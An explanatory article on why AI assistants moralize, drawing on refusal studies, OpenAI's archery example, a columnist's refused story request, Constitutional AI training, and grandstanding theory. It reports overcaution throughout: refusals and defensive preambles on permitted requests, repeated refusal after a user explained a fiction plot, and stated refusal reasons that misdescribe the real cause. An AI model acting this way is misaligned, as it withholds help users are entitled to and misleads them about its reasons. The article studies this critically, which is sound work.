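# When an AI assistant's moralizing reads as grandstanding to users

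## What does moralizing look like in an AI assistant's reply?

Moralizing means telling someone, unasked, that what they want or do is morally wrong or doubtful. In an AI assistant's reply, it might be a reminder that a joke could hurt someone, or a refusal that explains why the request was wrong. It is a by-product of training assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests and take care with others. Users may see it as a sign of a responsible product. They may also hear a lecture, or something close to what philosophers call moral grandstanding, which is moral talk meant to make others think well of the speaker's morality.

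### Refusals and face

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, so it can continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on judgments about which replies are better. Typically, the model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a human reviewer or another model picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then adjust the assistant to produce more replies that score well. The score reflects both tone and content. Safety training is the stage that teaches the model to avoid harmful output.

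A refusal is a reply that does not deliver what the user asked for. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen program and the model refuses because of the word "kill". Over-refusal is a mistake about whether to answer, while moralizing concerns the manner of the reply, so either can easily occur without the other. For example, a model can be right to withhold instructions for stabbing someone and still lecture the user, or it can answer a harmless question in full and then add a warning.

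Long before chatbots, students of conversation asked why the manner of a reply matters. Their central idea is face, the self-image a person claims in front of others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to refusals by 16 language models. Following the standard theory of politeness, it divides face into the wish to have others value one's self-image and the wish to act without interference. Any refusal threatens both, since it disappoints the person who asked and blocks what they were about to do. People therefore soften their refusals with apologies, hedges and excuses, which usually lowers their own standing somewhat. For example, someone who refuses a friend a loan by saying "I'm short this month" admits a weakness of their own, whereas "You really shouldn't be borrowing" attributes the weakness to the friend.

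### Whose fault is the refusal?

Whether a refusal reads as moralizing depends largely on the reason that comes with it. Li and colleagues sort these reasons into four kinds, and the sample wordings below come from their codebook.

| Kind of refusal | Sample wording | Where the responsibility lands |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." | Left open |
| Capacity-based | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | The model's limits |
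| Policy-based | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | The developer's rules |
| Ethics-based | "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." | The request, and so the person who made it |

Li and colleagues distinguish policy-based refusals, which cite a rule somebody else made, from ethics-based refusals, which present the judgment as the model's own. The line between them is thin, because a company's safety rules themselves rest on ethical views. Ethics-based refusals were the most common kind in the study's sample.

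Not every ethics-based refusal is a scolding, though. The category includes any appeal to harm or illegality, even a plain "that could injure someone". A narrower label in the same codebook, negative stance, is closer to what people resent. It applies only to wording that calls the user's request or intent wrong. Writing "this request involves sexually explicit content" doesn't count, because it only names a category, but writing that the request "is inappropriate because it involves sexually explicit content" does. The two versions differ by only a few words, and a user in a hurry may not notice which one they got.

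### The forms that users call preachy

The plainest form of moralizing is a refusal that gives a moral reason. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, studied the language of chatbot refusals and found that they open contritely, then advise the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate". After lowering its status with the apology, the assistant raises it again by giving advice. Sometimes the advice is a general principle, such as "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect", one of the stock examples in the codebook of Li and colleagues. Including that sentence in a reply suggests that the user might dispute it, though hardly anyone does.

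Moral talk also appears in replies that do help. A defensive preamble comes before the answer and explains what the assistant won't do, or why it has to be careful, even though the user may not have wanted anything of the kind. An ethical caveat is a moral warning or reminder added to an answer. For example, a user asks for a script for haggling over a used car and gets a good one, but it ends with a line about being honest with the seller. The line takes only a few seconds to read, but it may offend the user by implying that they might be dishonest.

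A model may also moralize by giving unasked advice. If a user asks for help manipulating a relative, the model may answer with something like "Rather than trying to manipulate them, you should have an honest conversation." Li and colleagues call this a normative suggestion. Their codebook counts a suggestion as normative only if it treats the alternative as better than what the user asked for. If a user asks how to break into an account and the model instead gives steps for securing their own, it also hasn't helped with the request, but it has offered an alternative without treating it as better.

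The last form, unrequested reassurance, is the oddest because it seems kind. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the post that announced a new default-style model for ChatGPT, reprinted an older model's answer to someone who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The answer began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you," though the user had not suggested they were broken. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* collected complaints from Reddit about this manner, including the constant reminders to "take a breath". Some users wrote that they felt "infantilized" when they wanted information and the program responded as if they were panicking, and some cancelled their subscriptions. These few posts don't show how many people felt the same.

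Strictly, telling a user "you're not broken" is not moralizing, since it doesn't accuse anyone of doing wrong. Entrepreneur still classed it as "preachy", while OpenAI discussed it separately from moralizing, as a tone that could seem overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about the user's intent or emotions. The everyday word "preachy" is broader than the strict definition of moralizing, but both describe replies that judge the user without being asked to.

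Expressions of concern can also imply moral judgment. In one request sampled by Li and colleagues, a user asked where to stab someone to paralyze them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused, then urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. It is hard to call that advice unreasonable given the request, but Li and colleagues argue that such concern can weigh on the user much as open condemnation does, because it treats the request as a symptom of something wrong with them. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is based on the text alone, without testimony from users.

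### One question about archery, answered twice

The same OpenAI post contains the most useful public example of a defensive preamble. It shows replies from GPT-5.2 Instant and its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, to a user who wanted help with "the trajectory calculations for a really long-distance archery scenario". The user didn't mention a purpose or a target.

GPT-5.2 Instant started with a yes. It could help with the physics and the math. Before the sentence was over it had turned to what it could not do, namely calculations or guidance "aimed at accurately hitting a real target at long range". Such work "can meaningfully increase weapon effectiveness", so the model would keep to "safe, non-actionable help". A menu of five permitted activities followed, among them sums with fictional numbers and a simulator for a game or story. Only then did the physics arrive, beginning with the textbook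 formula for how far a projectile flies without air resistance:

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

Here R is the range, v the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. The model added formulas for height and flight time and a note on drag. It then set conditions again, writing that the user should keep the request within certain forms "to stay on the safe side". The reply ended with a question about whether this was for a game, a story or physics learning, "or for real archery".

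Several of these lines make sense only if the user might intend harm. In the first restriction, the model treats shooting at real targets as dangerous, although that is what archers ordinarily do, and its phrase about weapon effectiveness treats sports equipment as an armament. Further down, the model offered to write code as long as it stayed "framed for learning or fiction", and not for hitting something a given number of meters away. The closing question may be the strangest part, because the model presents "real archery" as the answer that would call for more care, when the user had asked about archery.

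Yet the reply never describes the request as wrong, "inappropriate" or "unethical", and it includes no principle about respect for life. The words "I have to" present the limit as imposed from outside the model, roughly as a policy-based refusal does, while the remark about weapons gives potential harm as a reason. Under the codebook's strict test, the reply would probably not count as negative stance. The tone is more defensive than condemning, as though someone might later accuse the assistant of having helped, and the suspicion is only implied.

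GPT-5.3 Instant also started with a yes, then asked for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass, the distance and the wind. It used the same formula and worked an example in which an arrow shot at 300 feet per second would travel about 845 meters in a vacuum, but realistically 200 to 350 meters in air. OpenAI commented that the older model answered after a lengthy preamble about what it could not help with, while the newer one answered directly.

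The two replies differ less in substance than in manner. The older model supplied the formula and offered to compute the range from a speed and an angle, so a user with a real bow could have got the 845-meter figure from either model. But the newer model also offered the launch angle, the arrow's drop and its speed at impact, which is the aiming help the older one had ruled out. Someone who prefers the newer reply may be glad to lose the suspicion, or may just be glad of the extra help. One pair of replies, chosen by the seller, isn't enough to tell which.

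### The stated reason, and the missing figures

OpenAI said it made the change because users had reported that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or replied in ways that felt "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. According to the post, the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" and tones down "overly defensive or moralizing preambles". The post gives no figures for either claim, but it reports that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) fell by 26.8 percent with web search and 19.7 percent without it on questions in fields such as medicine and law.

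The main tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same release, check whether a reply contains content that company policy forbids, so a moralizing reply and a polite one can score the same. Compared with its predecessor, the new model's share of acceptable replies fell from 0.926 to 0.866 for sexual content and from 0.923 to 0.895 for self-harm, but rose from 0.832 to 0.921 for nonviolent illicit behavior. The card does not connect these changes with the gentler tone, and the mixed results make it hard to conclude that the gentler tone simply made the model less safe.

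In its announcement, OpenAI praised GPT-5.3 Instant's answer about San Francisco for dropping "you're not broken", but the answer still contained a less abrupt version of that reassurance. The model told the user in the first sentence that the trouble is "not usually because there's something wrong with them", and near the end that it was "Not a personal failure."

Both models have since been replaced. OpenAI called GPT-5.3 Instant its "previous production model" when it documented GPT-5.5 Instant, and Wheatley (2026) reported in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* that ChatGPT was running GPT-6 by October 2026. The complaint outlasted GPT-5.2, at least among users of a rival product. In July 2026, the technology columnist Grush (2026) described in *I used to love Claude* how he had used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to plan a short story in which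 aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude declined, saying it was uncomfortable presenting as fact something that would affect a real religion. It declined again after Grush explained that, as part of the plot, the aliens' evidence might turn out to be forged. When he entered the same prompts in a new conversation, he got his story without comment.

This is one man's anecdote, and the poll that ran with the column adds little. Of 168 votes, 36 percent were for Claude having become "way too preachy" and 39 percent were for no problems at all, but the voters were readers who had chosen to click on an article about Claude getting worse. The episode does show that a complaint of this kind can combine what the model wrote, how the user took it, and what he did next. The model wrote a refusal that cited discomfort over religion. Grush felt that Claude "seemed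 to think I was manipulating it", which is his inference about the model's opinion of him. He then tried again until he got through, and warned his readers.

What models say, how users perceive it, and what users do next are separate questions that need different evidence. Researchers can establish what models say by collecting replies and coding the wording, as Li and colleagues did; they did not ask users anything, which they list as a limitation. To learn how people perceive the wording, researchers have to show them replies and ask. To learn whether people then drop the plan, rephrase the request, or switch to a different assistant, researchers have to observe their behavior. Answering one question does not settle the others, because a user can be unbothered by a real lecture, feel judged by a neutral sentence, or resent a lecture and still take the advice.

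## How often do current models moralize, and what in training produces it?

Recent models usually moralize when they refuse a plainly harmful request. They seem to do it much less with ordinary requests, but researchers have measured that far less well. The best figures for harmful requests come from a study of refusals that Li and colleagues published in August 2026.

### Sixteen models, 200 harmful requests

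Li and colleagues took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that a safe model should decline, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. The prompts cover 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to copyright infringement. Sixteen models answered all 200 prompts, producing 3,200 replies. Only twelve of the models are distinct, because the other four are repeats run in reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

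The labels have three layers. The first records whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all. For replies that did not comply, the second records the main reason given, and the third records whether the refusal was outright and which of eleven features its wording had, such as an apology, an expression of concern or a negative stance. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and GPT-5.5 then labelled the full set.

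The models refused in 77 percent of cases, complied fully in 17 percent and complied partly in 4 percent. In most of the rest, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could write anything. Of the refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited policy and 1 percent cited inability.

Negative stance is a better measure of moralizing than ethical reasons, because a refusal can give an ethical reason without scolding. When each model's rate is weighted by its number of refusals, about 62 percent of refusals take a negative stance, which is nearly half of all 3,200 replies. The rate varies widely among the twelve models in standard mode.

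| Model | Ethical reason | Negative stance | Normative suggestion | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 61% | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 89% | 88% | 54% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 78% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | 29% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 91% | 44% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
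| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84% | 57% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 72% | 48% | 61% |

GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, and the two Llama models mostly did the same. These three are the oldest models in the group, and their refusals often follow a template. The newer models don't always pair a moral reason with condemnation of the request. GPT-5.3 gave an ethical reason in 87 percent of its refusals but condemned the request in only 61 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro condemned the request in 91 percent of its refusals, including many where its main reason was one of Google's rules or where it gave no main reason.

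OpenAI promoted GPT-5.3 Instant as less preachy than its predecessor, but Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's refusals of harmful requests were no less judgmental than GPT-5's. This does not contradict OpenAI's claim, which was about questions the model could have answered safely. Li and colleagues also did not test GPT-5.2, the predecessor in OpenAI's comparison.

Some of this condemnation is easy to defend because many of the prompts are vile, but it is harder to defend when the prompts concern suicide and self-harm. The models were gentlest there, apologizing and expressing concern most often, yet they still took a negative stance in about 40 percent of refusals. Li and colleagues point out that people who are suicidal or self-harming may already be ashamed, and that British clinical guidance is for professionals to avoid judgment.

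The rates were stable when the team repeated the exercise on 13 of the models with 262 prompts, about half of them new. Rates for individual features moved by 3.4 percentage points on average. The table's column for normative suggestion is only a rough guide, however. The two human coders agreed on it completely, but GPT-5.5 matched them only moderately, with a kappa of 0.585 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Claude Opus 4.8, which the team tried as a second judge, reached 0.237 and found only 6 of the 20 cases that the humans had marked. The column for negative stance is more reliable, with a kappa of 0.791 for GPT-5.5.

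The larger limit is that every request was harmful by design, so the study measures how models moralize when they have some cause to. It does not measure how users react to it. The sample is also not fully current, since the two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are newer than any OpenAI or Anthropic model in it.

### The apology went and the judgment stayed

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. OpenAI's models became more judgmental as they apologized less, while Anthropic's were already judgmental in early 2024, when Claude Opus 3 combined apologies with strong judgments.

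The models rarely replaced the apology with another way of saving the user's face. None of the sixteen hedged a refusal with a phrase like "I'm not sure I can", and only 3 percent of refusals gave an explanation before the "no". Practical help was more common. The models offered to assist with something else in 55 percent of refusals and supplied a safer alternative in 39 percent. A person refused by a recent model is therefore likely to get a firm no, a moral reason and a useful substitute, but no apology.

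In an article published online in August 2025, Zappavigna described the older style of refusal using appraisal analysis, a linguistic method for tracking how a text evaluates people and things. These refusals opened with an apology, then made judgments of propriety throughout, which positioned the chatbot as the defender of the right values in opposition to the user. In later counts, the apology has nearly vanished from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the judgments remain. A refusal without the apology is at least more consistent in tone, though it may also be colder.

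Models don't moralize about every controversial subject. In *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, de Keulenaar (2025) put 526 of the most controversial questions from Reddit forums to eight models, including GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, all since superseded. Questions that moderation software rated as high risk drew refusals or normative language, while those that were merely controversial among Reddit users drew inconsistent tones. An earlier conference version (de Keulenaar, 2024) described the models as drifting between agnostic, diplomatic and academic answers to controversial questions, sometimes treating the same question differently on a second try. A possible explanation is that someone has already decided what is unacceptable on risky questions, and the model repeats that decision, but no one has done so for the merely controversial ones. If so, moralizing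 depends more on what the developer considers risky than on how much people disagree about the morality of a subject.

### Outside the harmful requests

Outright refusals are rare on the ordinary or merely sensitive subjects that most people ask chatbots about. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as abortion, policing and religion. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time, GPT-5 1.2 percent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese.

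The models gave four kinds of reasons: the text was too long, it broke content policy, it could not be verified, or it carried legal risk. None of these is a moral reason as such, although the policy reasons have some moral content. GPT-5, for instance, declined to repeat the page on ethnic stereotypes because it contained "derogatory stereotypes about protected groups".

Dai and colleagues also give grounds for distrusting any reason a model states for refusing. GPT-4.1 cited length in almost 70 percent of its refusals. It gave that reason for refusing to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times over several rounds of testing. A stated reason is wording the model has learned to produce when it refuses, and it may have little to do with what set off the refusal. The same caution applies to the newer study, in which 70 percent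 of refusals cite ethics. Users read an ethical reason in those refusals, but a moral judgment may not have caused them.

The rates also change over time. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related pages rose from 20 to 60 percent in the last two weeks of August 2025, and GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent in early September. OpenAI announced neither change. Any measured rate therefore describes a model only at the time of testing, and sometimes the developer has since changed the model without renaming it.

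If refusals are this rare on ordinary subjects, most of the moralizing on them must come in helpful replies. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, looked for it by giving six models statements of plans, such as "I'm thinking of campaigning for" a named politician, and coding the replies as praise, neutral or criticism. The models, chosen in June 2024, included GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet. When the plan involved supporting or opposing a news source, most of the models praised or criticized it more than 70 percent of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 88 percent of replies, but Claude 3 Sonnet did so in only 35 percent.

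In a second experiment, with 2,016 statements about everyday acts such as lying to a partner or helping old people, Claude was no longer reserved and judged about as often as the other models. All six models' verdicts agreed fairly well with human participants' ratings, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.81. Peterson calls the underlying problem a reticence-alignment dilemma. A model that stays silent about users' plans cannot also respond to them as a decent person would. Developers want silence on political plans and a response to moral ones, but the two can't be cleanly separated. When one test used the statement "I'm overwhelmed and I'm just gonna be a feminist," Claude replied that it had no strong opinion on feminism, then recommended meditation and counseling and warned against rash decisions.

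These rates define moralizing broadly. They include praise as well as criticism, and under the coding instructions even "However, it's important to consider" counted as criticism. Praise doesn't tell someone they are wrong, but a model that answers one plan with "That's great!" and another with a list of considerations has judged both, and the user who gets the list may notice.

A more recent comparison suggests the opposite. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models, including GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek v3.2, with the top-rated human replies to 11,565 posts on online advice forums. One poster described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top human reply called it textbook abuse and told her to leave. The model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behavior made her feel. Across the posts, the models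 hedged more than people did and used therapeutic language evenly across all topics, while people reserved it for some.

The refusal study, which found no hedging, included none of these four models, so the contrast may come partly from the choice of models. It may also depend on who is being judged. In the example, the absent partner escapes criticism, whereas in a refusal the user is the only person to criticize. Chatbots are milder than people on an advice forum, so the refusal studies don't show that chatbots are more moralistic than people in general.

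Nobody seems to have counted ethical caveats in ordinary answers on a large scale, and the closest available data is on medical caveats. *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of 41 models published in November 2026, found that 85 percent of 35,055 replies to mental-health questions recommended consulting a professional, and 11 percent included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one of the models added the disclaimer less than 2 percent of the time, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added it 91 percent of the time. Patients and caregivers were referred to a professional in 95 percent of replies, compared with 66 percent for clinicians asking about the same case. Moral caveats may not follow the same pattern as disclaimers about qualifications, but the variation between models suggests that this type of caveat is largely the developer's choice, since many models of the same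 generation rarely include it.

### What raters and written principles rewarded

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best public account of how that choice enters a model, though it is now four years old. It describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of written principles in place of human labels. The work began from a failure in an earlier project, where the company had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two replies. The workers rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which can't hurt anyone, and the models learned to give them. After one objectionable question, a model might keep evading for the rest of the conversation.

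Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would instead "always engage and explain why it refuses". Moral reasons in refusals were therefore a goal, at Anthropic at least. The team thought that an explained refusal was more transparent and more useful than a canned one. But explaining an objection to a harmful request nearly always means saying what is wrong with it, and that counts as an ethics-based refusal under the 2026 codebook, often with a negative stance.

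The method had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful prompt. The researchers then had the same model criticize its own answer in the light of one principle and rewrite it, and they repeated this up to four times with principles drawn at random. The rewritten answers became training material. One of their printed examples starts with someone asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught:

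- The original answer gave tips, such as picking small items when the store is busy.
- The first rewrite called stealing unethical and illegal, advised against it, and suggested food banks.
- The next critique called that answer "perfect". The model rewrote it anyway, with hardly any change.
- A third critique then asked for discouragement "in stronger terms", and the new version added that theft would harm "others and yourself" and ended, "Please do not commit a crime."
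- The last rewrite, made with young children in mind, dropped the legal point and closed with advice to act "in an ethical and respectful manner towards others".

The first rewrite removed all the dangerous content. Later rounds added mostly moralizing, because the procedure required the model to find a fault each time, and it did. The team found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, when they scored such rewrites with a reward model trained on human choices, the average harmlessness score rose with each round while the helpfulness score fell. They warn that these scores are less reliable at the high end. Averages over many prompts also don't show whether harmlessness scores rose because of the added moralizing or because the last traces of harmful content were removed.

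In the second stage, a model replaced the crowdworkers. It read two replies to the same prompt along with one of sixteen principles and chose the better reply, and its choices became training data for a new reward model. Three of the principles warn against moralizing: one against replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", one against sounding accusatory, and one against a "condescending, reactive, annoying or condemnatory" tone, though it also favors moral awareness. Each comparison used one principle chosen at random, so roughly four in five carried no such warning. Under another principle, the model simply had to pick the reply that was "more ethical and moral", and under yet another, the reply that someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might give. A model following either could reasonably prefer the reply with more moral talk.

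The principles for the first stage encourage moral correction even more strongly. One has the model rewrite its answer to "politely point out any harmful assumptions from the human". Anthropic's researchers were thus asking for moral correction in one list and penalizing preachiness in the other. It would be unfair to make much of this, since they say they chose the principles ad hoc, for research. But it does show that the tension was already in writing less than a month after ChatGPT's release.

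Crowdworkers who compared the paper's finished models rated the new ones, which explain the harm, as more harmless. But the researchers had told them to prefer replies that explained the harm over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people would like having the harm explained to them without that instruction.

### Why optimization overshoots

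Training can produce moralizing even if no rater, human or not, enjoys it. It is enough that raters slightly prefer replies that sound harmless and that moral talk makes a reply sound harmless. Training against the reward model can then turn that slight preference into a strong habit.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out the mathematics for a related fault, the tendency to agree with users against the evidence. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model built on human choices.) Its analysis shows that the direction of drift depends on whether the behavior and the reward go together in the model's replies before this training, and that to a first approximation this comes down to a gap in average scores. The algebra is the same for any behavior that a reply either has or lacks, so it can serve for moralizing by analogy.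 Let p be the share of replies that moralize at the outset, and g the average score of those replies minus the average score of the rest. As optimization begins, the share changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × g

for each unit of optimization pressure. If g is positive, moralizing spreads. If it is negative, moralizing dies out.

Some invented numbers show how quickly training can amplify a small preference for moralizing. Suppose that a fifth of replies moralize and that each scores half a point more than it would without the moralizing. Under the standard model of how raters choose, a half-point gap means that a rater picks the moralizing reply 62 percent of the time. Training multiplies the odds of moralizing by e raised to the power of the pressure times the score gap. With a pressure of 4, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, so the odds rise from one to four to nearly two to one, and the share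 of moralizing replies rises from 20 to 65 percent.

Each real reward model has to be measured to find out whether it has such a gap, and in which direction. The 2026 analysis found in its sycophancy experiments that reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration it considered.

Bai and colleagues saw something that looks similar in models they trained for too long. These models became "overly harsh" with harmful prompts, or put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their answers to them. The researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model said no, explained at length why racism is unjust, and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Models that weren't overtrained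 could be harsh too. In one of the paper's ordinary samples, a user asked whether one can trust Asians, and the model called the question's stereotypes "incredibly offensive" and suggested therapy.

The sweet version clearly resembles the "you're not broken" that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in 2026. The resemblance makes it easier to see why users use the same word for scolding and unrequested comfort, though it doesn't show how OpenAI's model came to use the phrase.

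The team tried several remedies. They rewrote principles to discourage accusatory replies, which is where some of the warnings against preachiness come from, and reported that this "seemed to improve behavior", without figures. They also limited the judging model's stated confidence to between 40 and 60 percent, because when it reasoned step by step before choosing, it tended to end up almost certain that one reply was better, and training on those verdicts led to more extreme replies. Under the formula, this limits the gap that the reward model learns from any one pair to about 0.4, compared with more than 4 for a verdict of 99 percent. The amount of moralizing may thus depend on technical settings that don't reflect anyone's view of ethics.

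### Near misses at a direct test

That account is plausible, and parts of it rest on good evidence, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested it directly. A direct test would involve training the same starting model with and without the suspected reward, then counting how often each version moralizes.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closest to showing how training produces moralizing. It studies a model trained to argue about moral dilemmas, with a reward derived from its own judgments, and compares its answers on the first and second pass through the same dilemmas. On the second pass, the model explored problems less and gave verdicts more. Its sentences got shorter, and it less often reasoned back to a cause with "because" and more often derived a duty with "must". The reward favored words of necessity more than any other feature of style. Half of the features that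 the study could replicate were significantly linked to reward, and 82 percent of those moved in the direction the reward favored. This is good evidence that a reward can select a preachy register even when no one has asked for it. But the model was trained in moral argument rather than safety, and it responded to dilemmas rather than to users' requests.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) makes the broader claim that RLHF is the "primary driver" of lofty moral language in models. Its analysis found that models with this training share a rich vocabulary of universal principle, and that small models sound much like large ones from the same family. Li and colleagues also found that size explained little, at least for Llama, where the small and large versions differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points across features of wording. Reasoning mode made even less difference, 2.0 points, although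 Qwen3-32B did give more ethical reasons with it, 83 percent against 75. Something other than size or reasoning must separate the models that moralize from the rest, and training is the obvious candidate. But models from one family also share a developer, a body of text and much else, and a comparison of finished models can't separate the effects of these from those of RLHF.

The main rival explanation is that models learn to moralize from the text they are first trained on, which contains a lot of moralizing. Peterson presumes that later training is mostly responsible but leaves the question open. The grocery-store example suggests that both matter. The model that wrote those little sermons had been trained only to be helpful, but it could already moralize, and it did so when given a written principle to look for harm.

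In the study of moral dilemmas, bulleted lists also became more common in the model's answers during training, even though the reward slightly disfavored them. A habit can evidently grow in training without the reward favoring it, so a rise in moralizing after safety training would not, on its own, show that the raters wanted it.

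## Can an AI system grandstand?

Grandstanding, as philosophers define it, depends on what the speaker wants. An assistant probably doesn't grandstand in the full sense, because there is no good evidence that it wants anyone's admiration. It may still come close, and the company behind it may come closer. Training can make a model moralize even if no rater enjoys the result, so a user who accuses an assistant of grandstanding may be attributing a motive that nobody had.

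### A wish for credit and a public remark

According to the philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2016), in *Moral Grandstanding*, a person grandstands when she wants others to think her morally respectable (the recognition desire) and says or writes something in public moral discussion to satisfy that desire (the grandstanding expression). She may want to seem exceptional, or merely decent in a world where she thinks hardly anyone else is. She may also want a group she identifies with to get the credit. Someone who wants admiration but keeps quiet isn't grandstanding, and neither is someone who speaks up about an injustice without caring how it makes them look.

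Most people have mixed motives, so Tosi and Warmke's test is whether the speaker would be disappointed to learn that nobody had come to think of her as she hoped. Suppose someone posts an appeal for a food bank, the donations arrive, and no one thinks any better of her. If that disappoints her, her wish for credit was strong enough for the appeal to count as grandstanding. Tosi and Warmke want to describe the clearest cases rather than give a complete definition, and they accept that there are also marginal ones.

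Since motive defines grandstanding, a true or sincere moral claim can still be grandstanding. Tosi and Warmke (2021), in *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression*, suspect that most grandstanders believe what they say, and add that some don't realize they are seeking status. They also point out that showing someone is grandstanding does not show that she is wrong, which people who use the word as an insult tend to miss. If a man condemns a factory for poisoning a river, he may be right even if he mainly wants his neighbors to admire him.

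Tosi and Warmke list the forms that grandstanding usually takes. For each form, the table gives a human example (most are theirs) and wording from assistants that looks similar.

| Form | In public argument | Similar wording from an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Piling on | Endorsing a petition that everyone present already supports | "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect," in a reply to someone who hasn't denied it |
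| Ramping up | One speaker wants a senator censured, the next wants her removed, and a third wants criminal charges | A reply about shoplifting, redrafted in stronger terms until it ends "Please do not commit a crime" |
| Trumping up | A political strategist condemns a president for saluting with a coffee cup in his hand | Restrictions on hitting "a real target" in an answer about archery |
| Excessive emotion | A driver reports pulling over several times a month, overcome at the sight of a homeless person | Calling the stereotypes in a user's question "incredibly offensive" |
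| Dismissiveness | Declaring that an opposing view doesn't deserve a conversation | Refusing a short story about religion again after the user has explained its plot |

An AI assistant's moralizing can look like grandstanding, but that doesn't settle whether it is. Tosi and Warmke warn that behaviors such as repeating a point or showing outrage are grandstanding only when a desire for recognition motivates them. People also repeat a point because they agree with it, or show outrage because they are outraged.

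### Which of the harms need a motive?

Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding is usually wrong. Listeners who notice how often moral talk serves vanity may become cynical about all of it. Constant outrage makes it harder to recognize when outrage is deserved, and harder to feel it. Speakers who try to outdo one another push their groups toward extreme views. In the 2021 article, they add that people become less free to challenge popular opinions or entertain unusual ones, and face worse consequences for changing their minds.

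Tosi and Warmke also object to grandstanding on grounds of respect and character. Moral discussion works only if most people use it to improve beliefs or behavior, so a grandstander who uses it for personal credit is free riding on everyone else's restraint. She may also set herself up as a superior judge of people she ought to treat as peers, and she makes a serious subject partly about herself. Tosi and Warmke grant that grandstanding sometimes does good, for example by rallying people to a reform that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

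An assistant could do some of the harm of grandstanding without wanting anything. If models attach moral warnings to harmless requests, the warnings become less useful as signs of real trouble, whatever caused the models to write them. Listeners can become cynical if they merely believe the speaker is showing off. An assistant's wording can also make it sound like a superior judge of right and wrong. The charge of vanity is different because it requires a self to promote. Rivalry hardly arises in a conversation with one user, though a training procedure that repeatedly calls for a stronger version of a response can have a similar result.

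### Can listeners recognize it?

To identify grandstanding, a listener has to know why the speaker spoke. Flowerree and Satta, in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, argue that listeners usually don't know this. They agree with Tosi and Warmke that nobody can observe another person's motives directly and that grandstanders choose words that sound like ordinary moral talk. Tosi and Warmke think context often makes up for this, since a listener may know the speaker's personality, history and tone of voice. Flowerree and Satta reply that people judge outsiders harshly and know little about what those outsiders have been reading or whom they have been talking to.

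In one example, Jim's brother-in-law, Dan, posts on Facebook that he is "disgusted by all the apathy" about the environment and tells people to do better. Jim concludes that Dan wants attention. But Dan cares passionately about the subject, had just read a series of alarming articles, and has no idea how he sounds to people like Jim. Jim is wrong about him even though the post is emotional and dismissive and so closely fits the list of typical forms of grandstanding.

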